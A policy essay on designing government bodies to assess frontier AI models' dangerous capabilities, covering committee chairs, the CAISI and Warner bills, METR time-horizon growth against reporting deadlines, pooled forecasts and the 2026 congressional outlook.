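Voting is a poor way to settle a technical question, as the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes showed. It would be better to let the people who ran the tests and collected the intelligence make the estimate, then show every member the draft and allow any of them to attach a dissent. Departments could limit their votes to the response. A long membership list would also do less harm, since a department with nothing to add about pathogens could read the paper without negotiating over it.

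Developers may still share less about an unreleased product with twenty people than with five, particularly if some of the twenty work for competitors. Warner's bill requires the board to include experts who work for AI companies. They would have to withdraw from any vote that would "directly and materially benefit" their employers, but it isn't clear that this rule would cover a vote on which capabilities count as dangerous, since that affects every developer a little.

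### Who should chair

Governments have tried four kinds of chair for bodies like this, and each has a different weakness.

| Chair | Access to the decision-maker | Expertise | Stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Complete | Political, rarely technical | May already have taken a public position |
| Economic department | Through the cabinet | Companies and markets | Has a duty to promote business |
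| Intelligence chief | Regular | Foreign threats and secret sources | Agencies may want to use the model |
| Independent official | Only what the law or the leader allows | Whatever the post requires | No department to defend |

A head of government who chairs the meeting hears the evidence directly, before anyone can soften it. But heads of government have little time, and members may hesitate to contradict one who has already taken sides, as President Biden had on the sale of US Steel. The prime minister will chair Britain's new Cabinet committee on AI. That arrangement makes much more sense for a body that takes decisions than for one that has to establish what a model can do.

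The Commerce Department employs the people who test AI models, controls exports and helps American companies sell abroad. When it announces that a model is dangerous or safe, outsiders can't tell whether the tests or trade talks determined its conclusion. This is a more serious problem than the usual complaint that an economic department will favour industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's decision to take Fable 5 offline is evidence against that complaint.

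An intelligence chief has no industry to promote and sees secret reports about who might misuse a model. But the intelligence agencies have their own stake in the most capable models, and the chief needs other people to explain the test results. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, has the further problem of recommending policies that his own analysts may have to judge.

An independent official has no department to defend. Australia's director-general of national intelligence, whom the law protects from dismissal, is close to independent in this sense. Such protection would be harder to establish in the United States. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the sole head of a consumer finance agency at will. That agency enforced the law, and the courts might rule differently on an official who only gives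 advice. Even then, a president could refuse to meet an official he had not chosen.

Warner's bill takes a different approach to independence. The board's members would elect the chair to a single term of up to two years, so the chair would not owe the job to the president or be seeking a second term. But a chair who came from the NSA or the Treasury would still be thinking about a career there, and the bill's provisions on the board give the chair no right to see the president.

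Much of this difficulty comes from asking one person to do two jobs. An independent chair is best for the estimate, because that is where a stake in the answer does the most damage. Access matters more for the response, so a cabinet member or the head of government could lead it. The foreign investment committee already divides the work roughly this way, with the intelligence director writing the threat analysis and the treasury secretary running the negotiation. The second chair could try to rewrite the first chair's estimate, so the rules would have to require that the decision-maker receive it unedited.

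### What a statute can secure

Memorandum 25 lasted about 19 months before President Trump replaced it. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the House bill, argues mainly for continuity. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that Congress should write CAISI into law but wanted it to focus on technical standards.

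Groups with very different politics can support a statute because each worries about what the other side would do with an office without one. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, wants to guard CAISI's mission "against political turnover", by which it mainly means a future Democratic president who might give the office diversity goals. Democrats can point out that the Trump administration has removed one of CAISI's directors and stopped its publications.

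A statute can also bring money. CAISI has received only $30 million in total since 2024 and has 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to the America First Policy Institute, which recommends $50 million to $100 million a year. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that an earlier draft of Obernolte's legislation set the figure at $100 million. The committee's version has $20 million and lets the center use special hiring rules for only 15 technical experts. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Even the $20 million is only an authorized maximum, and Congress would have to provide the money each year in a separate spending law.

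The third benefit is that Congress would receive reports. Under the House bill, the commerce secretary would tell two committees each year which new AI capabilities could affect national security, including ones the director expects in the coming years. Legislators would also learn whom the center had consulted and where it lacked staff.

### What the House bill leaves open

The House bill shows how little a statute may guarantee. The commerce secretary would appoint the center's director, with no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so the White House could again force out a director within days. The director "may", but need not, publish assessments, so an administration could again keep them private. The law would expire after five years.

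Two of its clauses would help test results reach decision-makers. The director could send assessments and recommendations to the National Security Council without going through the commerce secretary. The director would also have a place in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convenes. But if a few cabinet members discussed a model by telephone, as happened with Fable 5, they could argue that the second clause didn't apply because nobody had convened a process.

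Another clause, which might have the opposite effect, would bar any government from using information that a developer had given the center to regulate the developer's related activities. Companies would share more if they knew that the information could not be used against them. But if a developer gave the center records showing that its model could take down a power grid, the center could tell the National Security Council, while the Commerce Department might be unable to rely on those records to restrict the model. A court would probably have to decide whether the center's own test results counted as information from the developer.

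### A leader who doesn't want to listen

A statute cannot make a president read a report or believe it. President Reagan bypassed the National Security Council during the Iran-Contra affair, even though a statute had established it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' review of Trump's national security memorandum on AI that accountability rules work only if the people enforcing them respect institutional checks, and he doubted that the Trump White House did. Officials have also neglected a statute that requires yearly public figures on software flaws.

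This argument is right about what a law can't do, but a law can make it harder for a president to ignore an assessment unnoticed. A president can ignore a memorandum in private. If a law requires a dated estimate, a record of dissent and a copy for the intelligence committees, ignoring the estimate leaves evidence that Congress can use in a hearing or a budget. Horowitz's co-reviewer, the former NSA official Vinh Nguyen, wanted Congress to put independent evaluation and its funding into the yearly defence bill for a similar reason, since a commitment in law is more credible than one that depends on a president's attitude.

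A different worry is that a law could give the executive too much power. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that officials could use an AI safety law to shut down models from companies they dislike. It calls for a clear threshold for government action and a hearing before a judge. One threshold it discusses, from an Anthropic draft, is contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

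An advisory body adds little to the danger Cato describes, because it cannot shut anything down. The concern applies more to the FRONTIER Act, another of Obernolte's bills. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A threshold of 50 casualties does not determine whether a model presents such a risk, because somebody still has to estimate how likely those casualties are. If the secretary first had to obtain a written estimate from another office, a judge could compare the order with that estimate.

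### How fast an assessment goes out of date

The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to write its report, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Comparing that deadline with how quickly models improve is one way to judge it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. It corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates show somewhat slower growth. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using a stricter standard of 80% success, and Anthropic (June 2026) said it was roughly four months.

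If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* days. The table applies this formula to several official deadlines.

| Procedure | Days | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA access under Warner's bill | 21 | 1.13 times | 1.18 times |
| Early access under Executive Order 14409 | 30 | 1.19 times | 1.26 times |
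| Export-licence dispute | 90 | 1.67 times | 2.02 times |
| Super Intelligence Force report, or the longest foreign investment case | 120 | 1.98 times | 2.55 times |
| Yearly report under the House bill | 365 | 8 times | 17 times |

If the slower estimate is right, evidence that the force gathered on its first day would describe models about one doubling old by the time the report came out. A yearly report would be three doublings behind just before the next one came out. The America First Policy Institute proposes that CAISI report every quarter to the national security adviser, the intelligence director, cabinet members and congressional leaders, with a secret annex. Quarterly reports would keep the gap below one doubling at the slower rate.

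METR has warned that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks cannot measure longer horizons well. In May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months from that model's evaluation in March, it would be about 76 hours by December, nearly five times as long as METR can reliably measure. This measure therefore can't show whether the trend has continued, sped up or slowed down since the spring. Most of the tasks also involve software, and a model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

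The table also overstates the problem for assessments of a single model. If testers find in October that a model can write a working attack, it can still write one in February. Their report becomes outdated mainly when someone gives the model better tools or finds a new way of using it. General claims, such as that no model can yet do something or that a certain safeguard is enough, go out of date quickly. A committee should date these claims and state when they expire.

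A permanent committee can do much of the work before a case arrives, which weakens the common objection that committees are slow. It can agree on the questions, clear its staff for secret material and decide what would count as a serious jailbreak, which nobody had done before the dispute over Fable 5.

Preparation can save only so much time. Testers with 21 days will run fewer attempts than testers with 90, and will miss more. The deadline should therefore apply only to the first estimate, and testing should continue after it. If a model goes on sale after three weeks and the testers find something worse in the seventh week, the board can revise its estimate, as long as the board still exists and the testers still have access to the model.

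### A board or a lead agency?

Giving one agency the job of assessing AI is simpler than creating a board. The agency can start at once, and it is clear who is responsible for mistakes. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA this role for hacking risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and applies it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch its errors.

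In her article, Mingyan Liu proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, while government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and cannot freely take outside work, so they do not depend on the developers whose models they would examine. This would be a cheap improvement, but it would provide more independence from the companies than from the government. The centres she names already work under contract for the Defense Department, so their assessors might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold was wrong.

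Warner's bill also separates the roles. The board would develop the method for deciding which capabilities are dangerous. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The standards institute would keep a public-model registry and report violations to the attorney general. The scheme would be compulsory, unlike the arrangements under Executive Order 14409 and the House bill. A developer that broke the rule would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, and could otherwise face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. A leading developer could easily afford that minimum, which comes to $36.5 million a year, though a court could set the fine higher.

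However, the board would do little to combine political, military and economic advice. It would write test methods and recommend good practice on matters such as cybersecurity. Its listed duties do not include advising the president about a particular model, and none of its members would represent the diplomats. By contrast, the director under the House bill could take a finding to the National Security Council, but the bill creates no committee to weigh it.

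### A council for technology as a whole

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on the subject, proposed a much more senior body in its 2021 final report. The vice president would have chaired this Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, and a presidential assistant would have run its daily work. The council's job would have been to reconcile security, economic and scientific priorities and to write a national technology strategy.

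A vice president is an attractive choice of chair, with good access to the president and no department to defend. The council could also have considered both the danger of a model and the drawbacks of restricting it. But it was a strategy body with "competitiveness" in its name. Its staff would have had to handle an urgent question about one model alongside their work on semiconductors and biotechnology, and might have assumed from the start that a delay was a loss. The council would also have needed someone else to do the tests. The proposal is better suited to planning what to do about AI over five years than to assessing what a model released next month can do.

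### Experts who work for the legislature

All of these bodies would belong to the executive, so legislators would depend on the president's officials for their information. Congress once had its own source, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to study technical questions for its committees. The office's board had equal numbers from each party. In 1995 a new majority stopped funding the office. The law that created it was never repealed, so a statute evidently doesn't guarantee that Congress will keep funding a body.

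A new office of this kind could tell members of Congress whether an administration was describing a test fairly. A president could not order it to stop publishing, as White House officials did with CAISI. It would be weaker on secret intelligence, which the agencies could be slow to share, and companies might fear that political opponents would leak what they told it. The old office also had a reputation for taking too long, and its major studies often took well over a year. A new office would work best by checking the executive's assessment after it was made, or by giving a second opinion on whether the testing methods were sound.

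Legislators are already making ad hoc arrangements to respond to AI incidents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new caucus of more than two dozen House members that plans to act as a "rapid-response body" when AI systems malfunction, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Democratic committee leaders have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Neither arrangement gives Congress its own testers, and industry contacts may tell members only what their companies want known.

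### Pooled forecasts

The quickest alternative to a committee is a set of separate forecasts. Testers, intelligence analysts and outside specialists could each privately estimate the chance that, for example, a model will break into a test network within 200 attempts. An official would report the average and the range. Nobody would have to negotiate wording, and the exercise might take an afternoon. The forecasting tournament for intelligence analysts gives this approach some support.

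Forecasts improve only if somebody scores them, which is difficult for the dangers that matter most. If a forecast of a serious attack persuades the government to delay a model, nobody will learn whether the attack would have happened. Organisers could score only questions that later tests or events can answer, and they would need many of them. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 85 forecasts with known outcomes to detect that events forecast at 10% really happen 20% of the time. With five such forecasts for each new model, organisers would need 17 models.

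Pooling also adds little if every forecaster relies on the same test, and it cannot settle the political choice of how to respond. But a committee can use pooled forecasts too. If members recorded their estimates before the first meeting, the chair could see where they disagreed, and members who had disagreed with the majority could not later claim otherwise.

### The bills after the November elections

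Roll Call reported that the House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill on CAISI in June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills in his package had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any bill Congress does not pass before new members take their seats in January 2027 has to start again.

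Democrats won large majorities in November, but not large enough to pass laws alone. Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The National Law Review notes that the administration has opposed binding safety rules, and expects AI measures to need support from both parties or a place in a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. But Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the 2027 defence bill was itself in doubt because of disputes over spending and Iran.

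The House bill on CAISI has a better chance of becoming law than Warner's proposal for compulsory NSA access, which is more likely to be vetoed. The House bill passed committee unanimously, has the general support of the White House science adviser, and gives no one the power to regulate. It leaves so much to the administration that it is a weak safeguard, but this also makes it easier for the administration to accept. Crowell & Moring name Warner as the potential chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, where he could ask the agencies for many of the same facts without a new law.

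Democrats also disagree among themselves. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, which would reduce the bill's bipartisan appeal. Members of the party have proposed measures ranging from voluntary standards to an independent AI safety agency and a ban on the most advanced systems.

A select panel on AI could bring together members of Congress who oversee intelligence, trade and technology, much as an interagency committee brings together departments. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled one out by October. In November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions.
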